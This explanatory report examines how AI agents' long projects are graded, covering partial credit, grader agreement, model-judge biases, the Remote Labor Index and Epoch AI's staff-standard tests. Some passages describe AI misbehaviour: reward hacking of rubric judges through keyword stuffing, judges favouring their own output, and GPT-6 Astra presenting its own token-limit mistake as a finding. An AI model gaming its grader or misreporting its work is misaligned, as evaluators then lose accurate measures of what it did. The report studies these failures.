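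The best model, Grok 4.5, passed 13 tasks (28.3%) with a passing score of 0.95, and 9 tasks (19.6%) when passing required a perfect score. Its average score was 0.51. Of the 782 runs by 17 models, 50 reached 0.95 and 241 scored below 0.05. The other 491 made some progress, and 90 of them scored between 0.75 and 0.95, almost twice the number that passed.

Li and colleagues conclude that partial credit is necessary for ranking models, since ten of the 17 models had no perfect scores. Partial credit separates agents that nearly finish from those that barely start, but it is less reliable for finer distinctions. Four models each passed one task, and their average scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.32. If the standard deviation of scores across tasks is about 0.3, which is plausible given how widely the runs were spread, each average over 46 tasks has a standard error of about 0.04, so most of the differences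 among those four models could be due to chance.

In 14 near misses, an agent stopped early with a score of at least 0.75, apparently believing it had finished. Li and colleagues attribute this to weak checking by the agents. But seven different models stopped on the same legal task, all with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. They may all have missed the same real requirement, or the hidden checks may have required something that the instructions didn't make clear, in which case these runs include false fails. A reference solution earns full marks on every task, which proves that the checks can be satisfied but not that an agent could work out what they require. A lawyer could probably determine which explanation is right by reading a few of the seven attempts.

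The tasks are also much shorter than the benchmark's name might suggest. Runs had a 90-minute limit, and most unsuccessful ones ran out of time. Li and colleagues kept 46 of 120 candidate tasks, requiring each to have a solution or simulator to check against, and adjusted the difficulty by repeatedly running DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Its successor, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), has 77 tasks, allows three hours and runs the checker every 30 minutes. Repeated scoring shows when an agent destroys correct work, which a final score can't show. It also exposed faults in the grading system, including files left over from earlier checks and hidden grading data that leaked into later stages. In a project lasting several weeks, scoring at intervals would help testers find when the work went wrong, as long as the agent learned nothing about the hidden checks.

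### Professional work scored by code

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han et al., 2026) applies automatic scoring to a much wider range of work. More than 250 experts supplied projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. These projects became 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, from manufacturing to law, though 323 of the tasks were still waiting for quality checks. The agent has up to five hours on a computer with the software the work requires.

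In most cases, a program compares the agent's product with the expert's. It might check that the figures in a financial workbook match to within a set tolerance, or measure the distance between the surfaces of two 3D models. Many tasks combine a pass/fail check with a score. For example, if the agent writes instructions for a metal-cutting machine, the program first checks that the cutting tool won't collide with anything. An attempt that fails gets zero. If it passes, the score depends on how closely the part matches the intended shape.

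Sun and colleagues use model judges only where they see no alternative, as with video clips and rendered scenes. Even then, the judge answers narrow yes-or-no questions about what is visible, and a program adds up the answers. The researchers reject any task that could be scored only by asking a model whether the result looks right. Experts still play an important part in the grading, but in advance, by supplying the reference and reviewing how much an acceptable answer may differ from it.

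Partial credit again gives a different picture from complete success. The table shows two agent systems that both used GPT-5.5, OpenAI's Codex and a simpler one that Sun and colleagues wrote themselves, called ALE-Claw:

| Difficulty tier | Codex: full marks | Codex: average score | ALE-Claw: full marks | ALE-Claw: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term (67 tasks) | 38.1% | 64.7% | 32.8% | 67.4% |
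| Full-Spectrum (55 tasks) | 22.7% | 36.0% | 23.6% | 41.1% |
| Last-Exam (38 tasks) | 0.0% | 11.2% | 2.6% | 12.8% |

On the easiest tier, Codex earned full marks more often, but ALE-Claw had the higher average score. Neither lead is large, and a buyer's choice should depend on how much an unfinished product is worth to them. A financial workbook with one wrong formula may take only a minute to fix if someone knows where the error is. Otherwise, someone may have to check the entire workbook, and a score of 90% won't reflect that extra work.

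This kind of scoring leaves out tasks that have no objective target to check. Sun and colleagues give "Design an RPG game with monsters" as an example of a task they would reject for this reason. They would accept a task to reproduce a particular existing game, since a program can make the same moves in both versions and compare the results. In that task, as in MirrorCode, someone has already made the creative decisions. A games company would usually want a new game designed, and would have to judge whether it was fun.

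*LongWoF-Bench* (2026) applies a similar filter to its 778 tasks, excluding those with ambiguous products or unreliable checks. An agent's success rate on the remaining tasks may not apply to the excluded ones.

*sudo L7* (2026) includes more open-ended work by giving a model judge much more freedom. Its 60 software engineering tasks include criteria for how clearly the agent explains its decisions and whether it honestly reports what it did. For 44 of the tasks, programs also run tests or other fixed checks, but the judge receives the results only as evidence. The judge, GPT-6 Sol, reads the log, runs the code and can open the finished application in a browser. An attempt fails outright if it misses certain criteria.

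This is closer to how an experienced engineer would review the work, and a test that wrongly rejects a good solution need not decide the grade. But the score then depends heavily on the judge's judgment, which testers would need to compare with that of human engineers. The judge also works in the same computing environment the agent used, so testers have to guard against anything the agent may have left there to influence the grade.

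## How often graders disagree: GDPval, LH-Bench and the NeurIPS reviewing experiment

Testers usually check a model judge by comparing its grades with those of experts, as OpenAI did for PaperBench. But experts also disagree with each other. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted. Such disagreement limits how closely any judge can match the experts. If two experts give the same pass-or-fail verdict on 70% of projects, a judge can match only one of them on the other 30%, so its average agreement with them can't exceed 85%.

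### Percent agreement and kappa

*Percent agreement* is the share of projects on which two graders give the same verdict. Graders who never looked at the work would still agree on some projects by luck, so researchers often report *Cohen's kappa* instead:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each grader passed as many projects as they actually did but chose them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

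Suppose two graders each pass half of 100 projects and agree on 80. By chance they would both pass 25 and both fail 25, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.6. Now suppose they each pass 90 projects and never fail the same one. They still agree on 80, but chance agreement is 82% and kappa is −0.11. Kappa can also be this low on very hard projects, where nearly every attempt fails, because two graders can agree on most of the failures but not on which attempts succeeded.

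Agreement depends heavily on what the graders have to decide. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, the criteria are mostly computed values, required fields and formatting rules. Experts agreed on 99.8% of verdicts, and a model judge agreed with them on 96.2%. In some of its errors, the judge failed work for not using a particular wording when the experts accepted an equivalent. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts rated conversations for skill at resolving conflicts and managing projects. Even after several rounds of practice at rating consistently, their kappa was only 0.45 to 0.64, which researchers usually call moderate.

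### GDPval: professionals compare finished work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations for *GDPval*. The average task takes about seven hours and the longest take several weeks. For 220 of the tasks, other people in the same occupation saw the request and reference files, then ranked unlabelled work by models and a human professional. The comparison was not perfectly blind, because graders could sometimes guess the source from the style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

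Each comparison gives a grade *g* of 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is

$$A = 1 - |g_1 - g_2|$$

so a tie and a clear preference count as half an agreement. Human graders agreed with each other 70.8% of the time by this measure. An automated grader running on GPT-5 agreed with them 65.7% of the time.

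Guessing would give about 50% agreement. Human graders agreed with each other about 21 points more often than that, and the automated grader agreed with them about 16 points more often, so the five-point difference is roughly a quarter of the human graders' agreement beyond chance. If chance agreement is 50%, kappa is about 0.42 between humans and 0.31 between the automated grader and humans. Both are probably too high, because chance agreement rises when one side usually wins. GPT-4o beat the human professional only 12.5% of the time, and two graders guessing at that rate would agree on 78% of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues found more agreement on weaker models, so 70.8% may overstate how well professionals agree about the best agents' work.

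Some of the disagreement is about which of two usable products is better. When other experts re-examined the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they preferred the model's work in 23% of their ratings. They most often rated it acceptable but weaker than the human's, and in about 29% of ratings they called it bad or catastrophic. Graders might agree more often if they only had to say whether they could use the product.

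Experts took an average of 109 minutes to grade a task for the first time, compared with 404 minutes to do the task. If that ratio held for a 160-hour project, one review would take about 43 hours, and three independent reviews would take about 130 hours in total.

The automated grader is much cheaper, but Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because it couldn't grade them reliably. It had no internet connection, so it couldn't grade work that involved finding music online. It could run only Python, which ruled out three software tasks. It also lacked some fonts and handled non-speech audio poorly. The 65.7% figure excludes these tasks, so it covers only work that suits the grader.

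*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) applied three newer, inexpensive model judges to GDPval tasks. The judges agreed with one another on 72% to 77% of comparisons. One judge agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (72%), but with so few comparisons the true rate could be from about 55% to 85%.

### Observable boundaries in LH-Bench

Graders can agree more often when a rubric defines exactly what separates one mark from the next. In *LH-Bench*, Gupta and Chandwani (2026) tested two rubrics on 92 runs in which agents turned design files into working websites. Three model judges read the logs and marked each criterion from 1 to 5. A language model wrote the first rubric, which had eight criteria and general labels from "Inadequate" to "Expert". Experienced front-end engineers wrote the second, which had four criteria and tied each mark to events that a judge could find in the log.

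| Pair of judges | Kappa, model-written rubric | Kappa, expert-written rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Claude and GPT | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.46 | 0.60 |

One of the engineers' criteria is about design tokens, the named colours, fonts and spacings that a whole site shares. A score of 3 requires a token file that covers at least four of six categories, and code that uses it. A 4 also requires the agent to have created the file before it built any components. Two judges can look up when the file was created and get the same answer. If the criterion were "good planning", each judge would have to decide what good planning is and how much of it deserves a 4.

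The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of observable events, because the two rubrics also differ in length and subject. Nearly all of the improvement came from the Gemini judge moving closer to the other two. Still, the pattern across criteria fits the explanation. Kappa was highest (0.67) for whether the agent built and checked the site, and lowest (0.34) for how well it organised the components, which is harder to reduce to events.

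But observable events can be poor evidence of quality. An agent can create a token file at the right moment and still put the wrong colours in it. To earn a 4 for checking its work, an agent must open a preview and fix at least one thing it sees there, so an agent whose first version had no visible faults would presumably get a 3.

The model judges agreed very little with the one human expert, who made 135 side-by-side comparisons of the finished websites. On individual runs, kappa was 0.06 for the judges' marks based on logs and 0.08 for their separate marks based on screenshots. Gupta and Chandwani emphasise that the expert and the judges both ranked Gemini's agent below the other two. With three agents, though, two random rankings would put the same one last a third of the time. Part of the disagreement may also reflect the expert's personal taste, which can't be separated out with only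 one expert.

Gupta and Chandwani also had human experts compare the agents' teaching videos. A model judge matched the experts' result in 52% of 275 comparisons, with a kappa of 0.08. Gemini's videos won 48% of comparisons according to the judge and 34% according to the experts, probably because the judge gave too much weight to polish and too little to accuracy. The expert-written rubric for websites made the judges more reliable, but there is little evidence that it made them more valid.

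### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS has twice tested how consistently experts judge research that took months. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers sent a random tenth of submissions to two independent committees, each normally with at least three reviewers and a more senior area chair. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the first experiment, analysed it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues reported the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

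| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | about 39% | about 35% |
| Kappa, calculated from the counts | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| One committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | 49% | 51% |

The 2021 disagreement rate slightly understates disagreement because it counts withdrawn papers as agreements. Authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing the first reviews. The committees disagreed on 26.6% of the remaining 764.

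About half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if a different committee had reviewed the submissions. The committees agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. In 2021, one committee chose 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. The two committees also reached opposite decisions on 24 papers even though each committee was unanimous.

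Many of the disagreements were about borderline papers. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might easily go the other way, and counting those cases as agreement lowers the 2021 disagreement rate from 23% to 16%. Afterwards, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the chairs the other committee's reviews. In 48% of responses, the chairs said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own decision, and in 7% they said the other committee had been right.

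NeurIPS accepting a single paper by an agent would be weak evidence that the paper was good, since another committee would have about an even chance of rejecting it. Testers would learn more by submitting many of the agent's papers and comparing their acceptance rate with that of papers by human researchers, because luck would affect both rates in the same way.

Agreement also doesn't prove that a decision is right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. They therefore compared reviewers' scores with the number of citations each paper had received seven years later, on a logarithmic scale. The correlation was 0.05 for the 414 accepted papers, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 for the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers that they traced. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers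 and bad at identifying good ones.

The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in citations. Accepted papers also have similar scores, which lowers the correlation even if reviewers can tell good papers from bad across all submissions. And citations measure influence, so a careful paper on an unfashionable subject may get few. Still, among accepted papers, citations correlated much more strongly with reviewers' confidence in their own reviews (0.25) than with their quality scores. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers are more likely to cite.

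### Why graders disagree, and what to do about it

Some disagreement comes from unclear criteria. Two graders may both think a report is thorough but disagree about whether "adequate documentation" includes a worked example. The obvious remedy is to rewrite the criterion, and it is easy to test the new version by having people grade the same reports again. Cortes and Lawrence recommend scoring papers separately on clarity, rigour, significance and originality, and letting the organisers decide how to combine the scores. Otherwise each reviewer privately chooses the weights. Narrow criteria can work well for model judges too. In *FinProBench* (2026), which draws its criteria from real financial documents, four model judges reached a kappa of 0.76 on yes-or-no questions.

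Graders can also understand a criterion in the same way and hold work to different standards. *Calibration* on shared examples helps with this. The graders mark the same few projects independently, compare their marks, discuss the differences, and keep the agreed cases as reference points. When one grader is simply harsher than the rest, a statistical correction is enough. Cortes and Lawrence's model divides each score into three parts:

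$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here *f*ᵢ is the quality of paper *i* as reviewers generally see it, *b*ⱼ is how harsh or lenient reviewer *j* is overall, and *ε*ᵢⱼ is reviewer *j*'s particular opinion of paper *i*. The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Correcting for harshness therefore removed only about 9% of the total variation, and the rest was about half shared judgment and half personal opinion.

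Calibrating graders can't settle a disagreement of principle. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), three experts rated AI responses on mental health, and when one gave a high score, the others tended to give low ones. They disagreed most about the most dangerous cases, because they worked from different clinical approaches. An average of their scores would reflect none of the three approaches. It is better to report the scores separately, or to decide in advance which standard applies.

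A calibrated model judge also needs checking on examples not used to tune it. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, adjusted a judge of code quality until it gave the same mark as people on 80% of 15 examples. On the full set of 54, agreement fell to 51.9%, which implies about 41% on the 39 new ones. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a model supplied the reference marks for those 39, so some of the judge's apparent errors may be errors in those marks.

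The third cause is mistakes, such as missing an incorrect proof or an earlier paper with the same result. More reviewers make it likelier that someone will notice. They also average out personal opinions, though with diminishing returns. With *k* independent reviewers per committee, Cortes and Lawrence's variances imply a correlation between two committees' average scores of

$$r_k = \frac{1.28\,k}{1.28\,k + 1.27}$$

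This gives a correlation of 0.50 for one reviewer, 0.75 for three and 0.91 for ten. The actual correlation in 2014 was only 0.55 with about three reviewers per committee, possibly because reviewers on the same committee influenced each other. Three opinions formed that way carry less information than three independent ones. Graders should therefore record their marks before they discuss the work.

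Averaging scores works badly when only one reviewer has found a fatal flaw, because the other reviewers' scores will outweigh that reviewer's. *Adjudication*, in which the graders examine the evidence together or a further expert decides, works better. In its 2021 experiment, NeurIPS normally accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, but rejected four such papers because the organisers considered them fatally flawed.

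*PHMForge* (2026) describes a more detailed procedure, which its developers used to check test scenarios about industrial maintenance. Two experts rated 30 scenarios, and on seven of them their ratings differed by at least two points on some aspect. Each expert first reread the disputed scenario alone, with the other's score visible. If they still disagreed, they discussed it with a third person. The developers then revised the scenario and had it rated again, or dropped it if there was still no agreement. The same steps would suit disputed grades for an agent's project, except that dropping every disputed project would probably remove much of the open-ended work.

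Testers also have to consider how large a difference they hope to detect. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), agents with extra written guidance scored 0.39 points higher than agents without it, but the two experts' ratings of the same work differed by 0.67 points on average. With a handful of projects, the 0.39-point gain could easily have been luck, though a larger sample might still have established the effect.

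### Biases of model judges

Adding more model judges helps only if they make different mistakes, and they share many biases. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reviews evidence that judges can change their choice when the order of two answers is reversed, and that they tend to favour long answers. Testers can correct for order by running each comparison both ways. Length is harder to correct for, because a longer report may be more complete.

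Judges may also prefer their own output, but this is hard to measure because a strong model's work may deserve a higher mark. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that comparing a judge's marks for itself with its marks for others can suggest bias where there is none. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead subtracts a trusted reference mark from the mark the judge gives its own answer. If a judge gives its own report 8 and a rival's 6, and experts give the same marks, there is no sign of bias. If the experts give 6.5 and 6, the judge has overrated its own report by 1.5 points. It makes sense to check that the judge doesn't overrate everyone else's work by the same amount.

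The size and direction of the bias vary between models. In *UDA* (2025), models judged answers to the same set of questions, and their ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% below to 90% above those of other judges. The other judges were also models, so these figures may partly reflect shared biases.

On GDPval's professional tasks, the automated grader, which runs on GPT-5, agreed less with experts about the output of strong OpenAI models. Strong work is harder to compare in any case, but the grader came closer to the level of agreement between humans when it graded other companies' models. Patwardhan and colleagues think self-preference may be the reason. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that recent models still preferred their own output to better human work in tests on Epoch AI's own work. Using a judge from a different developer than the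 agent's is a simple precaution, though it doesn't remove a shared preference for length or polish.

### Work made to please the judge

Testers normally measure a judge's agreement with people on ordinary work. An agent that can see the judge's scores, or a model trained on them, may produce very different work. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random error. Raising the bias can therefore raise the score even if quality stays the same or falls.

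A judge that is right about every report except the 1% that contain a certain phrase, which it always passes, would do extremely well in a comparison with experts. But an agent that discovered the phrase could put it in every report, and the judge would pass them all. Wahi describes a real case in which an automatic optimiser found that a judge rewarded particular keywords and rewrote the agent's instructions so that every explanation began with a standard introduction full of them. The scores went up even though the introduction contained nothing useful.

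Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how a judge's errors grow under this pressure. They trained a small model to answer medical and science questions, using a model judge's rubric marks as the reward. Before training, their weaker judge agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of the medical criteria. Among the criteria that this judge newly credited during training, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With their stronger judge, which agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria before training, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

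Even accurate marking did not guarantee better answers. The panel matched human graders about as well as human graders match each other. With the rubric, it preferred the medical model trained with the stronger judge to the untrained model on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by about one point but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.9. About 90% of the weight in the analysed rubrics rewarded including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted material, so the model had learned to include more.

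No people took part in that last comparison, so the panel could be wrong about which answers were better. But model judges usually favour long answers, so the panel's preference for the shorter ones is more convincing. The study used single answers to questions, and the problem could well be worse in long projects. Testers should therefore measure agreement again on the finished work, with experts who grade a random sample without seeing the rubric or the judge's marks.

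## Remote Labor Index and Epoch AI's own tasks: finished work judged by people

In the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, people compare an AI's finished work with a professional's version of the same project. For its Automation Reports, Epoch AI tests models on work its employees do regularly and judges the results by the standard it applies to its own staff. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did at least as well as the professional on 41.3% of the Remote Labor Index projects, but it didn't meet Epoch AI's standard on any task.

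### Buying finished freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the job site Upwork. Each project has a brief, the input files and the product the professional made. The work includes animation, building plans, 3D models, music, data dashboards and web games. One brief is for five short 3D animations of a pair of earbuds, along with the 3D models.

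The professionals reported an average of 28.9 hours and $633 per project. The medians are only 11.5 hours and $200, because a few large projects, up to 450 hours and $22,500, raise the averages. Mazeika and colleagues describe the times as roughly log-normal. A log-normal distribution with this mean and median would put about 18% of projects above 40 hours and 8% above 80, so probably fewer than 20 of the 240 would take a person more than two working weeks.

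Freelancers sold their old work for $41 a project on average, a small fraction of what it had cost to make. Testers who need human versions of month-long projects could buy them the same way instead of paying someone to redo the work. But freelancers choose what to sell and may offer work that turned out unusually well, which would set a high standard for the agent. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, also wonder whether such small payments gave contributors enough reason to make the tasks realistic.

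The selection of projects also affects the score, so 41.3% is not an estimate of the share of remote work that AI can do. Evaluators had to be able to view the product in a web browser and judge it immediately, so the benchmark leans heavily towards visual work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve teamwork or talking to the client, which agents would probably find harder. They also left out most commercial writing, partly because models could already do much of it.

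### Three votes on what a client would accept

Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed rubric for each project, but gave this up because a design could meet every criterion and still fall short of professional standards. Instead, three evaluators independently read each project's brief and compare the agent's work with the professional's. Each judges the agent's work to be unacceptable to a reasonable client, as good as the professional's, or better, and the majority decides. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

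The evaluators are trained workers and subject experts. If the professional's product has a small flaw or lacks a minor component, they must forgive the same fault in the agent's. They give a written reason for each verdict and can stop reviewing once they find a flaw that makes the product unusable.

Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether a project passed, but they would have agreed almost as often by chance. The best agent at launch passed only 2.5% of projects, and two evaluators who each passed 3% at random would agree about 94% of the time. Evaluators also compared pairs of AI products, choosing one or calling a tie, and agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance. That is about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement, close to the kappa of the NeurIPS committees. However, ranking two failed animations, for example, is harder than deciding whether a client would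 accept either one.

The checks on individual verdicts are more reassuring. Mazeika and colleagues re-examined every pass. Two of them also regraded a random sample of 50 comparisons and found no false fails, which puts the false-fail rate below about 5.8% with 95% confidence. But a false-fail rate of 5%, which this sample can't rule out, would have roughly tripled the launch score, because nearly all the work had been rejected.

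An evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average, less than 1% of the time a professional needed for the average project, compared with about 27% on GDPval. Remote Labor Index evaluators could work quickly because so much of the early work was obviously bad:

| Problem | Share of AI products affected |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupted, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
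| Inconsistent from one file to another | 14.8% |

A product could have several of these problems. One agent delivered an 8-second video instead of an 8-minute one, and in another project a house's appearance changed between views. A program could easily have caught the short video, but human review is most necessary for judging poor quality, the most common problem.

Mazeika and colleagues expect reviews to take longer and evaluators to agree less as the work improves. The 20-minute limit they set at launch already looks short. In a later run, Claude Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring much more convincingly than earlier models had, and only a closer look showed that the prongs holding the stone were crude. A general evaluator could miss this flaw, though someone who knows jewellery might see it at once.

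As in METR's reviews of code, the agents get only one attempt, so some of the rejected products may need only a small correction.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

| Date | Highest-scoring agent | Automation rate | Approximate number of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

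Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gave Claude Fable 5's score as 16.1%. The difference from 15.8% may only be due to the number of projects counted. The benchmark's developers keep 230 of the 240 projects private, and 37 out of 230 is 16.1%, while 38 out of 240 is 15.8%.

According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, evaluators at Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, graded the July runs by hand to the same standard as at launch. The number of evaluators per project is less clear. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's leaderboard page, describes a majority vote of three, but Brand and Burnham noted in February that the developers hadn't stated the number for runs after launch.

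The agents' working conditions changed much more than the grading. In the original computer-use set-up, an agent had one hour by default. The average product cost $2.34 to generate, and no agent spent more than $30. By July, agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a powerful graphics chip when needed. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for the more expensive Claude Fable 5. A second agent reviewed each product like a demanding client, and the first agent revised its work until the reviewer accepted it or the budget ran out.

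Some of the rise since launch therefore comes from better working conditions. Extra time and software don't seem to have been enough by themselves, since Claude Opus 4.5 had both and still scored only 3.75%. The Center for AI Safety found that the reviewing agent improved results but doesn't say by how much. The July scores are easier to compare. Claude Fable 5 passed nearly twice as many projects as Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 8.3%, but Fable 5 also had three times the budget.

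The November score comes from the model's developer, Anthropic. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Scale Labs probably graded these runs too, since it does the benchmark's manual grading and invites developers to contact it for an evaluation. The jump from 15.8% is far too big to be luck, because each score, based on 240 projects, has a standard error of only 2 or 3 percentage points. A change in the agents' working conditions could account for part of it.

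Scale AI describes its manual grading as slow and expensive, which limits how often it can test new agents. The Center for AI Safety therefore built a model judge that opens both products in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the agent's. It set the judge's threshold so that the judge passed about 3% of the work of four earlier agents, as people had. On newer models, the judge was far too generous:

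| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the model judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did (rank correlation 0.90), so it could still help track relative progress. But a threshold that works on crude products can fail on products that merely look good. On a project to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. To catch this, a grader has to open the 3D file and look around inside it. Agents are still poor at operating this kind of software, and so are judges built from the same models.

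The Center for AI Safety also found that agents' success rates stay flat or rise slightly on projects that take people longer, so it concluded that a time horizon would not be meaningful here. A model may fail to transcribe a piece of music that a skilled person could transcribe quickly, yet finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Brand and Burnham looked at the ten public projects and found that many of the hours seem to go on fiddly details, as in the earbud animations, which took 60 hours. Such projects differ from a long software project in which early decisions constrain everything that follows, so the results are weak evidence of how agents would handle several weeks of dependent work.

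### Epoch AI's standard for its own staff

Epoch AI's project grew out of a smaller test by one of its researchers, Anson Ho. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026) argues that building complex benchmarks is a flawed way to predict when AI will be able to do people's jobs. Ho instead tested AI on tasks from his own work, and it failed every one.

The Automation Reports of October and November 2026 cover five categories of work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives graphic design and planning research projects as examples, and the work also includes coding, data analysis and running pilot experiments. Each task has a rubric that lists the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A model's score is the share of these requirements it meets, and Epoch AI would be content to hand a task over to a model that scored 100%.

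Epoch AI grades the tasks by hand and to its own standards, according to its profile page for the reports' lead researcher, *Kelly Hong*, which doesn't name the graders. Epoch AI's job advertisement *Researcher, Evaluations* suggests that one researcher chooses the tasks, designs the rubrics, runs the models and assesses the results. That researcher would know exactly what each criterion is meant to catch, but someone else would have to grade the same work to show whether the scores depend on the researcher's taste.

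In October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for the highest average, at 65%. In November, Hong tested six models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, but none of the six met the employee standard on any task.

Hong and colleagues warn against reading 65% as nearly two thirds of the way to automation, since models may be meeting the easier requirements. For instance, models suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could carry out. In November they also tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and a manager would have sent back all of the October work.

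No model met the standard, partly because of how Epoch AI chooses tasks. Before publishing the October results, it removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. If it keeps removing tasks that models can do, the remaining ones will always make models look unready. It would be better to keep counting the removed tasks as passes.

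Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre but fell short of an employee. The same analysis can therefore pass or fail depending on whether the grader compares it with a contractor's work or an employee's. This may explain some of the contrast with the Remote Labor Index, where an agent has to match a freelancer who worked from a written brief. Epoch AI expects its employees' work to reflect their knowledge of its earlier research, readers and house style.

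The employee standard also separated models that scored about the same on other tests. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164. The two also tied on Epoch AI's own tasks. Their successors were again roughly level on the index but 17 points apart on the tasks. Benchmarks tend to test work that is easy to grade, so the index may miss much of what Epoch AI wants from its staff. The 17-point gap could also be due to chance. If the gap between the two models had a standard deviation of 20 points across the five categories, its average would have a standard error of about 9 points, and a 17-point lead would be just under two standard errors.

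### The experiment that ran out of tokens

One of the October tasks shows the kind of error a knowledgeable reader can catch. GPT-6 Astra had to test other AI models in a pilot experiment, a small trial before a full study. It had to limit how many tokens each model could use, and it set the limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented this as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own setup was the cause.

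Many models use up tokens reasoning at length before they answer. When a model reaches the token limit while still reasoning, the experiment records a blank and treats it as a lack of ability, though the model may only have needed more tokens.

The report's 22% figure is accurate, and only the explanation is wrong. A checker that looked for a finished report would have found one. If it had also compared the 22% with the logs and rerun the code to see whether a similar share of runs failed, the report would probably still have passed, because the error is reproducible. A rubric with a criterion such as "reports how often runs failed" would even give the report credit for the figure.

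The mistake could also distort the rest of the experiment. If a model is given 100 questions, leaves 22 blank and gets 60 right, its score is 60%, or 77% if the blanks don't count. Neither is a good estimate of its ability. The first treats every blank as a wrong answer, and the second makes the test easier, because a model is more likely to run out of tokens on hard questions. Running the 22 questions again with a higher token limit would fix this. A study that compared several models without doing so would penalise those that reason longest, and could rank them in the wrong order.

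An experienced researcher would probably be suspicious of so many blanks and check whether those runs had stopped at the limit. The expert is needed mainly to discover the problem the first time, because a program can then look for it in every later experiment by counting the runs that hit the limit.

A side-by-side comparison with an employee's report might also have exposed the error if the employee had run the same models and found hardly any blanks. But an evaluator with 20 minutes and no knowledge of token limits could easily have preferred GPT-6 Astra's report because its result was more striking.

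### Graders who know which work is the AI's

*Blinding* means hiding from graders who or what produced the work. METR's maintainers and GDPval's experts reviewed unlabelled work, but the Remote Labor Index's evaluators know which work is the agent's. Their training also covers typical AI faults, such as unreadable text in images or a pixel image where the client wanted an editable vector file.

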